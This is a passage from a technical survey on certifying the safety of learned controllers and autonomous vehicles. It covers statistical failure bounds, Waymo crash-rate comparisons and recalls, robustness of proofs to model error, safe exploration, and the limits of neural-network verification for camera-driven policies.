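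Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observed that developers of the most critical software do not usually demonstrate rigorously that it meets its numerical requirements. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest". But such levels are enough for many machines. Demonstrating a bound of one failure in 10,000 hours takes 30,000 hours of operation without a failure, which a hundred warehouse robots complete in under two weeks.

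### Searching for rare failures

Engineers can make rare events common in simulation and correct for the change afterwards. Suppose the braking car keeps a margin of 2 metres for errors in its distance reading, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The margin fails when the reading is more than 2 metres too long, which happens on about one approach in 32,000. Estimating that rate to within 10% by ordinary simulation takes about 3 million runs.

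Importance sampling instead draws the errors from a distribution centred on 2 metres, so half the runs fail. Each failure is weighted by how likely its error is under the original distribution, divided by how likely it is under the new one. An error of exactly 2 metres counts as 1/2,981 of a failure. About 450 runs then give the same precision. The estimate of the failure rate in the simulated world is unbiased, but it depends heavily on the assumed errors. If the true standard deviation is 0.6 metres, the margin fails 14 times as often as estimated.

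Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way for a system to fail. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to find near-collisions in ACAS X. A learning algorithm chooses the disturbance at each time step. It receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for each unlikely disturbance. Under a normal distribution, ten successive gusts of one standard deviation each are about 20 times as probable as a single gust of four standard deviations followed by calm. The algorithm therefore favors a series of mild disturbances, which a human tester might never try. The method gives engineers concrete failures to study. Finding none does not prove that none exist, and the method does not estimate how often failures happen.

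### Guarantees from a calibration set

Engineers often use data to set a design quantity as well as to test it. The scenario approach, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed in the 2000s, gives a guarantee for this case. Suppose an engineer simulates $N$ random approaches and picks the smallest safety margin that would have prevented a collision in all of them. More generally, let the engineer choose $d$ quantities by solving a convex optimisation problem, with one constraint for each sampled scenario. The chance that the chosen design fails in more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new scenarios is at most

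$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N}{i}\, \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

For a single margin this is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, the same expression as before. With 299 scenarios, the engineer can be 95% confident that the margin covers at least 99% of new ones. Choosing five quantities at once with the same guarantee takes more than 900 scenarios. A network has thousands of weights or more, and training it is not a convex problem, so engineers use this formula for a few parameters outside the network, such as the margin of its safety filter.

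Conformal prediction puts an error bar on the output of any predictor, including a neural network. Suppose a program predicts how far the car will travel before it stops. Engineers run 99 calibration drives, record by how many metres the car overshot each prediction, and take the 95th smallest overshoot, say 1.4 metres. If the next drive comes from the same conditions, its overshoot is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, so the car will stop at most 1.4 metres past the predicted distance with at least that probability. This holds for any distribution of errors and any predictor, although a poor predictor gets a wide error bar. Engineers use the same calculation to bound the errors of dynamics models.

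The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn, and in about one set in twenty the true coverage is below 91%. It is also an average over conditions. If a fifth of drives take place on wet roads, the bound may cover every dry drive but only 75% of the wet ones. If 60% of drives are wet in winter, overall coverage falls to 85%, and the engineers can't detect this drop from the calibration data.

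Changing conditions also invalidate the other bounds, because each describes the distribution that produced its samples. Retraining the policy invalidates them too, an objection that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raised to relying on miles driven. Developers may update a policy every few weeks, unlike a medicine, whose molecule stays the same after its trial. Failures found by stress testing keep some value after an update, because engineers can rerun the same scenarios on each new version.

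### Trials of robot arms

Tests of robot arms usually involve few trials, because someone has to reset the scene after each one. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024), Joseph Vincent and co-authors aim for the tightest bound from the fewest trials. For tasks that a robot either completes or fails, they compute a lower bound on its success rate. For tasks scored on a scale, they bound the whole distribution of scores. As a rough guide to the precision, a standard inequality implies with 95% confidence that, after 50 trials, the true share of runs below any given score exceeds the observed share by at most about 17 percentage points. Vincent and co-authors checked their bounds in simulation, then used them on real hardware to measure how well a camera-driven policy performed in new surroundings. A bound holds only for the surroundings in which its trials were run, so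 a robot moved to a different kitchen needs new trials.

With few trials, it is also hard to tell which of two policies is better. If one succeeds 45 times in 50 and another 40 times, chance could easily explain the difference. Reliably detecting a true difference between success rates of 90% and 80% takes about 200 trials of each policy. Adding trials until one policy looks better makes a false winner more likely. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (David Snyder and co-authors, 2025) presents a test that lets experimenters check the results after every trial and stop early without raising the error rate.

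The Toyota Research Institute borrowed more directly from medicine in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), running randomised trials in which the person operating the robot did not know which policy was in control. Apurva Badithela and co-authors add simulated runs in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). They run some tasks both in simulation and on the robot, measure the simulator's average error, and use it to correct the result of many further simulated runs. They report that this saves 20 to 25% of the work on hardware, which is useful but too little to make failure rates of one in a million practical to measure.

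### Driverless cars

Road traffic provides far more data. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show they are safe. The American road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. If they were about as dangerous as human drivers, estimating their fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of non-stop driving by a fleet of 100 cars.

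Fleets have since grown well beyond 100 cars. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It published the update in September, according to CarScoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, made a separate comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Both sets of results appear below, in crashes per million miles.

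| Outcome | Analysis | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Waymo | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Crash that a person would report to the police | Teoh and colleagues | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Non-fatal injury | Teoh and colleagues | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |

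Human crash rates aren't directly comparable with Waymo's, because Waymo has to report almost every contact while people leave about a third of injury crashes unreported. Waymo bases the human rates on police-reported crashes in the same areas, excludes freeways, gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo doesn't make this adjustment to the human rates for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

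Teoh and colleagues avoided the correction by reading the description of each crash involving a driverless car and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They counted 64 such crashes and estimated that Waymo's crash rate was 0.25 to 0.40 times the human rate (95% confidence interval). Their judgements are subjective, but they counted doubtful cases against Waymo. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which helps to explain the low injury rate but not the low crash rate.

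The averages combine crash types with very different results. Waymo counts 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404, and 88 front-to-rear crashes, where human drivers would have had 169. A car can do little to avoid being hit from behind, and in the IIHS data, Waymo cars were struck in 13 two-vehicle rear-end crashes and struck the other vehicle in 2.

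Fatal crashes are still too rare to compare. The human drivers in the IIHS study had 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about one per 50 million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million miles, which would not be surprising even at the human rate. Waymo's current total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if nobody has died, and the company acknowledges that it has too few miles to give a separate result for deaths. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who has long studied the safety of these vehicles, says a billion miles are needed. Half that might be enough if deaths fell as sharply as injuries, because a large reduction is easier to detect.

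Koopman also points out that most of the miles come from places with good driving conditions, and few were driven in snowstorms or hurricanes. The results may not carry over to other cities or companies. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) notes that Waymo's competitors do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

Critics also dispute which human drivers should serve as the baseline. The current baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it shows that the cars are safer than present traffic, not necessarily safer than a careful driver. The newsletter author Miller (2026) disputes a report by the group Impact NYC, which found that Waymo cars have serious crashes more often than New York's taxis and other for-hire cars. Waymo's latest figures imply about 3 serious crashes, or one per 90 million miles, so for the report to be right,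 New York's professional drivers would have to crash even less often. But with so few crashes, the true reduction in the serious crash rate compared with ordinary drivers could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

Critics complained earlier that only Waymo had analysed its data. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* conceded that outside analysis would be more credible. The IIHS study now provides that analysis, although its mileage figures still come from Waymo. Together, the two comparisons are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than the average driver on the same city streets.

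### An average rate and a particular situation

In 2025 Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. The company recalled its software and said it had finished installing a fix on 17 November. On 6 November 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

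Later that month California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. Three had driven into closed construction zones, and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for problems with closed freeway lanes and police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

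Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus or closed-lane faults, so neither raised its crash rate, and its published comparison excludes freeways. A fleet can therefore have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still handle one dangerous situation badly every time it arises. The crash rate also averages over many software versions. Waymo describes the comparison as a check made after deployment and uses separate tests and simulations to decide whether each new version is safe enough to release.

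Those who want proofs conclude that critical functions need more than a good record. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that life-critical systems such as airliners need formal mathematical validation, and that engineers must design them so that this validation is feasible. For the school bus, one could prove that a planner never passes a vehicle labelled "school bus, stop arm out" in its input. But that proof would assume that the cameras and the trained network recognise the stop arm, and only measurement can show how often they do.

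### Combining the two

A proof can narrow what engineers have to measure. Suppose they prove that a supervisor prevents every collision with an obstacle as long as the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² and the distance reading is no more than 2 metres too long. A collision can then happen only if one of these assumptions fails. If engineers check each assumption in 30,000 representative stops and find no violation, each fails at most once in 10,000 stops, with 95% confidence. The collision rate is at most 2 in 10,000 stops, with 90% confidence, even if the two failures tend to occur together. This calculation does not depend on the driving network, so the measurements remain valid after an update to the network, unless the new version takes the car into different conditions, such as steeper or wetter roads.

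Engineers can also use a verifier to carry some test evidence over to a new version of a controller. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) bounds the difference between the outputs of two similar networks over a whole region of inputs. If a retrained policy's braking is never weaker than the old policy's by more than 0.01 m/s², much of the evidence from the old test drives still applies, provided the car passed them with some margin.

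Supervised systems allow a greater gain. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012), Bev Littlewood and John Rushby considered a complex component with a measured failure rate, backed up by one so simple that it may contain no faults. Suppose a network issues a dangerous command on one approach in 10,000, and engineers estimate a 1% chance that the supervisor has any fault. The probability that both fail on a given approach is then at most one in a million. Demonstrating that rate directly would take 3 million approaches without a failure.

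Butler and Finelli warned against multiplying the failure rates of two programs, since nobody can show that they fail independently, and both may fail on the same difficult input. Littlewood and Rushby instead multiply the network's failure rate by the probability that the supervisor has a fault. This is valid because a supervisor without faults works on every input, including those on which the network fails. The 1%, however, is a judgement about the proof, the model behind it and the sensors the supervisor relies on, and test drives cannot measure it directly.

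## Whether a guarantee survives errors in the model, including learned models

Every proof about a controller relies on a model of the machine, and no model is exact. When engineers have no usable equations, such as for a robot arm pushing an object across a table, they also train the model from data. Li and colleagues treat a learned model as part of the function they want to bound, so their verifier handles it like any other network. The resulting theorem is about the learned model, and whether it also holds for the real machine depends on how large the model's error is and how it grows.

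### How a small error grows

Suppose the model's prediction of the next state is never off by more than $\varepsilon$. Suppose also that the plant turns a gap between two states into a gap at most $L$ times as large one step later. If the prediction for step $k$ is off by $e_k$, then

$$e_{k+1} \le L e_k + \varepsilon,$$

because the plant magnifies the old error and the model adds a new one. Starting from zero, this adds up to

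$$e_k \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + \cdots + L^{k-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^k - 1}{L - 1}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 1.1$, the bound is 0.16 after 10 steps and 11.6 after 50. For $L = 0.9$, it never exceeds 0.1.

When $L$ is above 1, a better model extends the horizon only modestly. If a plan can tolerate an error of 1 and $L$ is 1.1, a model with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ keeps the error within that limit for 25 steps. Halving $\varepsilon$ extends this to 31 steps, and dividing it by ten extends it to 48.

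Feedback helps much more, because it changes $L$. For the earlier plant $x^+ = 1.2x + u$, with no limits on the command, $L$ is 1.2 if the controller fixes all its commands in advance, and an error of 0.01 per step can grow to 455 after 50 steps. If the controller instead measures the state at every step and applies $u = -x$, the closed loop is $x^+ = 0.2x$, and the error never exceeds 0.0125. Tube methods depend on feedback to keep the error bounded in this way.

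A proof that checks one step at a time avoids the sum. With $V = |x|$ and the same feedback, the next value of $V$ is at most $0.2|x| + \varepsilon$, so $V$ decreases whenever $|x|$ exceeds $1.25\varepsilon$. The state therefore settles to within about $1.25\varepsilon$ of the target and stays there. Guarantees based on Lyapunov functions, barrier functions and invariant sets can thus hold for an unlimited time despite model errors, while a reachable set computed over a long horizon may become too large to be useful. But $\varepsilon$ has to bound the error in every state of the region, including states that nobody has measured.

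### Where an error bound comes from

A Gaussian process is a statistical method that fits a function to measurements. At every point it gives a prediction $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which is small near the measurements and grows away from them. Under certain assumptions, the true function lies within $\beta\sigma$ of $\mu$ at all points at once, with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, use

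$$\beta = B + 4s\sqrt{\gamma + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

Here $s$ limits the measurement noise, and $\gamma$ measures how much information the data can carry. $B$ is an upper limit on the norm of the unknown function, and this norm is large for functions with sharp bends. With $s = 0.1$, $\gamma = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $\beta$ is about $B + 1.5$, so the width of the bound depends mainly on $B$.

The engineer has to supply $B$ because it can't be determined from the measurements, which may miss a narrow spike like the one in the braking policy. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that there is currently no way to derive $B$ from what engineers typically know about a machine. They studied SafeOpt, a family of algorithms that tune a controller on the real machine while trying to avoid unsafe settings. As far as they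 know, every earlier implementation replaced $\beta$ with a rule of thumb, usually the constant 2, which voids the guarantee. In their simulations, such constants led to errors outside the supposed bounds, and setting $B$ too low led to significant safety violations.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) addresses this problem by over-estimating the norm from data, and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. But functions with an arbitrarily large norm can fit any finite set of measurements, so such a proof must assume something about which functions are likely.

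Fiedler and co-authors prefer to assume a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the function can change. Suppose engineers test a braking model at speeds 1 m/s apart and find errors of at most 0.1 m/s². Every speed between the tests is within 0.5 m/s of a tested speed, so if the error changes by no more than 0.2 m/s² per m/s of speed, it cannot exceed 0.2 m/s² anywhere between them. Engineers can sometimes derive such a limit from physics or a detailed simulation. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports that the algorithm built on this assumption also performed better than existing ones on several classes of function.

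Conformal prediction doesn't require a norm or a slope limit, but its guarantee weakens over many steps. To keep a 50-step prediction within its bounds with 95% probability, engineers may need 99.9% coverage at each step, which requires at least 999 calibration samples. The bound also stops applying when conditions change, as they do when a new controller takes the plant to different states than the old one visited during data collection.

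For linear plants, engineers can skip the model and reason from recorded data. Jan Willems and co-authors proved in 2005 that if the recorded commands vary enough, every possible trajectory of the plant is a weighted sum of pieces of the recording. Suppose a recording of the plant above, whose equation nobody knows, contains two steps:

| State | Command | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.2 |
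| 1.2 | −1 | 0.44 |

Subtracting 0.2 times the first row from the second gives a state of $1.2 - 0.2 = 1$, a command of $-1$ and a next state of $0.44 - 0.24 = 0.2$. Because the plant is linear, this combined row correctly predicts its response, so the law $u = -x$ shrinks every state to a fifth of its size at each step. If a disturbance of up to 0.01 may have affected each recorded step, the factor still lies between 0.188 and 0.212, so the law stabilises every linear plant that could have produced the recording. Claudio De Persis and Pietro Tesi's *Formulas for Data-Driven Control* (2020) turns this reasoning into an optimisation problem that can be solved for a stabilising law directly from the data.

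The result extends beyond the recorded states because the plant is assumed to be linear, but a real plant may not be linear there. Scaled by three, the prediction is that state 3 moves to 0.6 under the command −3. If the actuator cannot push harder than 1, the state actually moves to 2.6, and the recording does not show this limit.

### Separating safety from performance

A controller can use a learned model to improve performance without relying on it for safety. Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011), in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, give a predictive controller two models. The first is a simple linear model with a fixed set $W$ that contains all its possible errors. Every plan must keep this model's predictions far enough from the limits that no sequence of errors in $W$ can push the real system past them. The controller uses the second, learned model,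 which may be a neural network, only to choose the permitted plan with the best predicted performance. If the learned model is badly wrong, the controller chooses a plan that performs poorly but still keeps the system within its limits.

The team tested this on a quadrotor by deliberately making the learning algorithm unstable, so that it learned the wrong corrections. The controller still kept the quadrotor from crashing into the ground. When the learning worked normally, the quadrotor caught ping-pong balls that a person threw.

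The proof still depends on $W$. In a simulation of a jet-engine compressor, Aswani and colleagues could calculate $W$ from the true equations, and they added a "subjectively-chosen" margin for numerical errors. For a real machine, they suggest estimating it from the errors that remain after fitting the model. Those errors are measured only at states in the data, so the proof also needs an argument that the errors at other states are no larger.

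This design also keeps the same safety margins however much the controller learns. *Planning to Learn* (Srinivasan, Panse and Chou, 2026) shrinks the margins when the unknowns are a few physical quantities in otherwise known equations. Suppose a steady wind may accelerate a drone by up to 1 m/s² in either direction, and one measurement will determine that acceleration to within 0.1 m/s². Whatever the result, the controller will then be able to cancel all but 0.1 m/s² of the acceleration. It can plan on this before taking the measurement, so it needs the wide margin only until then.

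The method runs in real time on a graphics processor and scales to a quadruped with 61 state variables and eight unknown joint-damping values. In a hardware test, it estimated in flight how strongly a small Crazyflie drone's thrust accelerates it. The guarantee holds only if the equations have the right form and all remaining disturbances stay within a known limit.

### Safe exploration

To improve its model, a controller needs data from states where the model is poor, but visiting those states may be dangerous. Berkenkamp and colleagues start with a policy that stabilises a small region and a Lyapunov function $V$. For each state on a grid, they use the Gaussian process to compute the highest value that $V$ might take one step later. They accept the state only if this value is below the current value of $V$ by a margin that accounts for the states between grid points. The certified region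 is the largest level set of $V$ made up of accepted states.

The controller may then experiment inside the region. Suppose the region is $|x| \le 1$ and the state is 0.9. If the model predicts that a command will lead to $0.58 \pm 0.3$, the controller may try it, since that whole range is inside the region. It may not try a command predicted to lead to $1.08 \pm 0.1$, since the next state could be outside. Among the permitted experiments, it chooses the one whose outcome is most uncertain, updates the model with the result and computes a new region. If the assumptions about the norm and the noise hold, the state stays in the true region of attraction with high probability, and the controller eventually explores everything it can safely reach.

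The experiment used a simulated inverted pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it back once it tilted past a certain angle. In the initial model, the mass was too low and there was no friction. The policy was a network with two hidden layers of 32 units. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one and still lay inside the true region, and the pendulum never fell.

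However, Berkenkamp and co-authors set $\beta$ to 2, because the theoretical bounds were too conservative. They acknowledge that the resulting bound holds with high probability for each state separately, but not for all states together. If the errors followed a normal distribution, the bound would fail at about one state in twenty. The pendulum result is evidence that the method can work, but the full theorem does not cover it. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) extends the approach to predictive control. The extended method bounds whole predicted trajectories and requires each to end in a safe set.

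### Neural Lander

Close to the ground, the air under a drone's rotors adds lift in ways that simple equations predict poorly. In *Neural Lander*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018) kept the standard equations of flight and trained a network to predict only the force those equations leave out. To collect the training data, an expert pilot flew a 1.47-kilogram drone for 350 seconds at heights from 5 centimetres to 1.5 metres.

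The controller subtracts the predicted force from the thrust it needs. But the force depends on the motor speeds, which the controller is trying to compute, so it uses the speeds from the previous step. This works only if the network's output changes slowly enough as its inputs change. The network therefore uses spectral normalisation, which rescales each layer's weights so that the difference between any two outputs is at most a chosen multiple of the difference between their inputs.

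Their theorem says that the position error shrinks exponentially to a radius of at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\lambda\,(K - L_a\rho)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the network's largest error, $\lambda$ and $K$ are controller gains, $L_a$ is the network's slope limit and $\rho$ limits how much the command changes between steps. A steeper network makes the radius larger, and if $L_a\rho$ reaches $K$ the guarantee disappears. Spectral normalisation controls $L_a$. It does not control $\varepsilon$, because the real force may change faster than the network can, and the theorem simply assumes that $\varepsilon$ is finite.

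In flight, the network reduced the height error on landing from 13 centimetres to zero and sideways drift by up to 90%. On a path that crossed the edge of a table, where the extra lift changes abruptly, it reduced the height error from 15.3 to 2.7 centimetres. Without spectral normalisation, the network sometimes produced unexpected commands that made the drone crash.

Shi and colleagues also report that the network generalises beyond its training data, which covered vertical speeds between −1 and 1 m/s. For descents of up to 2 m/s, its predictions followed the expected trends and were smoother than those of a network without spectral normalisation. However, the comparison included no measured forces at those speeds, so it shows that the extrapolation is plausible but does not bound its error.

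### Fast reachable sets for learned models

Most reachability tools are too slow to run inside a training loop or a controller. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, designed theirs for both, and for systems in which the dynamics model, the policy or both are networks. It represents a set of states as a simple kind of Taylor model,

$$c + Az + I,$$

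where $z$ ranges over a box that stands for the starting states and time, $A$ is a matrix, and $I$ is the error interval. This form always takes up the same amount of memory, so a graphics processor can handle many sets in parallel. To pass a set through a network, the tool encloses the output between two parallel linear bounds, which gives another set of the same form. It therefore keeps track of how the state variables depend on one another, which earlier tools lost by converting the set to a box at this point.

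Every operation in computing the reachable sets is differentiable, so training can reduce their size. Shen and Chou add a penalty for wide sets to the usual prediction error. They start with short predictions and lengthen them gradually, because the sets for long predictions are very large early in training. The resulting models predicted almost as well as ordinary ones and had much tighter reachable sets. To plan, the controller samples many sequences of actions, computes the reachable sets for each, and penalises sequences that might take the system into a forbidden region. It can then adjust the best sequence by following the gradient.

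On a network model with three hidden layers of 96 units, the tool was about 100 times faster than a standard CROWN implementation, but its sets were slightly looser. The largest tests compared each of its sets with 100,000 simulated runs, which can only underestimate the true set.

| System | State variables | Time covered | Computing time | Width relative to simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
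| Six quadrotors, coupled as if by springs | 72 | 2 s | 0.20 s | 1.37 times (average for positions) |
| Ten-joint arm | 40 | 1 s | 0.05 s | 1.8 and 2.0 times (position of the arm's tip) |
| Ten-joint arm, starting set split into 512 pieces | 40 | 1 s | 0.39 s | 1.5 and 1.4 times |

A single quadrotor with 12 state variables took 0.14 seconds, so six times as many variables increased the computing time by less than half. This is a large advance over the competition problems described earlier, which had at most 12 state variables, but the horizons are short. When Shen and Chou extended the horizon fivefold for a quadrotor with a neural controller, the sets became infinitely large on 42% of trajectories. On the rest, the median volume rose from 1.9 to 18.6 times that of the simulated set. Splitting the starting sets reduced the share of infinitely large sets to 24% and the median volume to 6.2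 times that of the simulated set.

In simulated tasks, planning with reachable sets succeeded about as often as ordinary planning when disturbances were small, and more often when they were large, especially for the quadrotor. On hardware, a Kuka arm pushed a T-shaped object to its goal around a forbidden area, planning about ten times a second, or five with the gradient adjustment. Shen and Chou describe this test as qualitative, so it shows the method is fast enough for a real robot but doesn't measure how often it succeeds.

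Shen and Chou also state that the guarantees hold "with respect to the learned dynamics". The planner represents uncertainty as a box around the starting state, but an error in the model accumulates at every step. If $L$ is 1, a starting error of 0.05 stays at 0.05, while a model error of 0.01 per step reaches 0.1 after ten steps and takes the state outside the computed set. Frequent replanning limits this growth, and Shen and Chou suggest adding calibrated bounds on the model's error, for example from conformal prediction. They list contact as a remaining difficulty. When a robot pushes an object, a difference of a millimetre can determine whether the two touch, so $L$ may be very large there.

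### Verified networks and a real lidar

In *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019), the University of Pennsylvania team behind Verisig tested whether verified networks are safe on a real machine. They used an F1/10 car, a small racing platform, which had to drive through corridors with 90-degree right turns. It steered by lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in many directions. The team modelled the car's motion with standard equations at a top speed of about 2.4 m/s, and computed each lidar reading from the geometry of the walls.

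The networks were trained with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. Verisig had to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre range would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take one corner. To keep its bounds tight, it split the range into pieces 0.5 or 0.2 centimetres wide, each of which took one to two and a half hours on average. It succeeded for seven of the twelve networks that used 21 lidar rays (the full scanner has 1,081). With 41 rays, two of the 100 pieces for one network were still unfinished after 24 hours, and with 61 rays no proof finished. The networks took only about a tenth of the time, and most of it went on the car and the lidar model, because each ray may hit one of several walls and the tool must follow every case.

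The team then tested the 21-ray networks in a real corridor with the same dimensions as the model. Each network drove the car ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. The following numbers of runs without a crash are totals across the networks.

| Networks | Reflective surfaces covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, proved safe (2) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
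| DDPG, not proved (4) | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3, proved safe (5) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3, not proved (1) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Two networks with valid proofs crashed in 18 of 20 runs because the lidar registers no obstacle when a laser ray bounces off a shiny surface, so a wall 1 metre away can look like 5 metres of free space. A larger $\varepsilon$ would not have helped, since no proof could succeed if every ray might be wrong by 4 metres. The engineers needed a different model of the lidar, in which some rays go missing. When they simulated one of the two networks with five rays near the corner removed, only 24% of its runs were safe. They could not train a network that coped reliably with such faults. A follow-up, *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), treats the reflections as adversarial noise.

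When the surfaces were covered, networks with a proof were safe in 91% of runs and networks without one in 90%, so the proof did not distinguish safer networks from less safe ones. Ivanov and colleagues nevertheless conclude that verification went together with safe driving in this case. The results do show that the lidar model was fairly accurate with the surfaces covered. The difficulty of the proof may be more informative than its existence. The two DDPG networks needed the smaller pieces, which suggests that small changes in input affect them strongly, and they did worst on the uncovered track. With so few networks, the training algorithm could equally explain the difference.

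### What could confirm a bound outside the data?

Engineers can't directly confirm an error bound for states outside the data, because measuring the error in a new state adds that state to the data and leaves the rest unmeasured. They need an assumption that connects measured states to unmeasured ones, such as a physical law, a slope limit or an unchanged distribution. Measured reliability also depends on such an assumption. Tests can refute any of these assumptions, and one that has survived tests in many different conditions deserves more trust. This is a good reason to keep known physics in the model and let a network learn only the remainder, as Neural Lander does.

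A monitor can compare each prediction with the next measurement and raise an alarm when the error exceeds its bound, but the alarm may come too late. Suppose the car is again on a wet road, where it can brake at only 4 m/s² instead of the 6 m/s² in the model. If it starts braking from 20 m/s at the last moment the model allows, its speed falls by 0.4 m/s in the first 0.1 seconds instead of 0.6 m/s. The monitor detects the error after one step, but the car can no longer stop in time. Testing the brakes gently beforehand would not have revealed the error, because the car can brake at 2 m/s² on both wet and dry roads. The test would have had to demand more than 4 m/s² while the car still had enough room to stop.

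The alternative is to keep the plant within states the data cover, as safe exploration does. This is practical for a pendulum with two state variables, but Neural Lander's network has 12 inputs, and covering every combination of ten values of each would take $10^{12}$ measurements. Its 350-second training flight could supply 35,000 at 100 measurements a second.

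## Whether large policies that act from camera images can be certified

Neural Lander's network has 12 inputs, whereas a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which is small for a camera, has 150,528 input values. Many robots now run on vision-language-action policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's movements. OpenVLA, an openly available one, has 7 billion parameters. Proving something about such a policy is difficult because the network is very large and because nobody can write the hazard as a condition on pixels.

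### How large a network can a verifier handle?

The vision benchmarks in the 2026 verification competition included networks thousands of times larger than the ACAS Xu networks. The table gives the results that Ladner and colleagues reported for the winner, α,β-CROWN.

| Benchmark | Parameters | What may change | Instances | Proved | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, photographs | 138 million | From one pixel to all of them | 18 | 18 | 0 |
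| Vision transformers, small images | 68,000–76,000 | Every pixel, by 1/255 of its range | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| MetaRoom, indoor objects | 0.5–7.4 million | Camera position by about 10⁻⁵ m, or angle by about 0.00025° | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Every pixel, at five sizes of change | 45 | 0 | 36 |

The parameter count alone is a poor predictor of how hard a proof will be. If the pixels change very little, most ReLU units stay either on or off, so the verifier has few cases to split. This helps explain how a verifier can handle a network with 138 million parameters.

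The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet16, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 instances unsettled. The designers had removed images that were easy to settle either way, so the unsettled share over all images would be lower. Attention in a transformer multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. If $q$ lies between −1 and 1, then $q \times q$ lies between 0 and 1, but a verifier that bounds the two factors separately gets −1 to 1. The designers also had to replace the usual normalisation step, which divides by a number that depends on the image. The two networks classify only about 60% of images correctly. Vision-language-action policies are also transformers, with up to 100,000 times as many parameters as these two.

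A proof in the first two rows shows that one particular image keeps its label under small changes to its pixels. It doesn't show that a car would recognise the same stop sign in rain or from another angle, or that the car would then stop. MetaRoom comes closer to robotics because the camera moves. But each proof covers about 20 micrometres of travel, so certifying a robot's approach to an object would take about 50,000 proofs per metre along a single line. Those proofs would cover only the label the network gives the object, so they wouldn't show whether the gripper closes on it.

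The traffic-sign networks failed in 36 of 45 instances, and nobody proved them correct in any of the other nine. A search program found the pixel patterns that caused these failures, and a real camera may never record such patterns, so the results don't show how often the networks would fail on the road.

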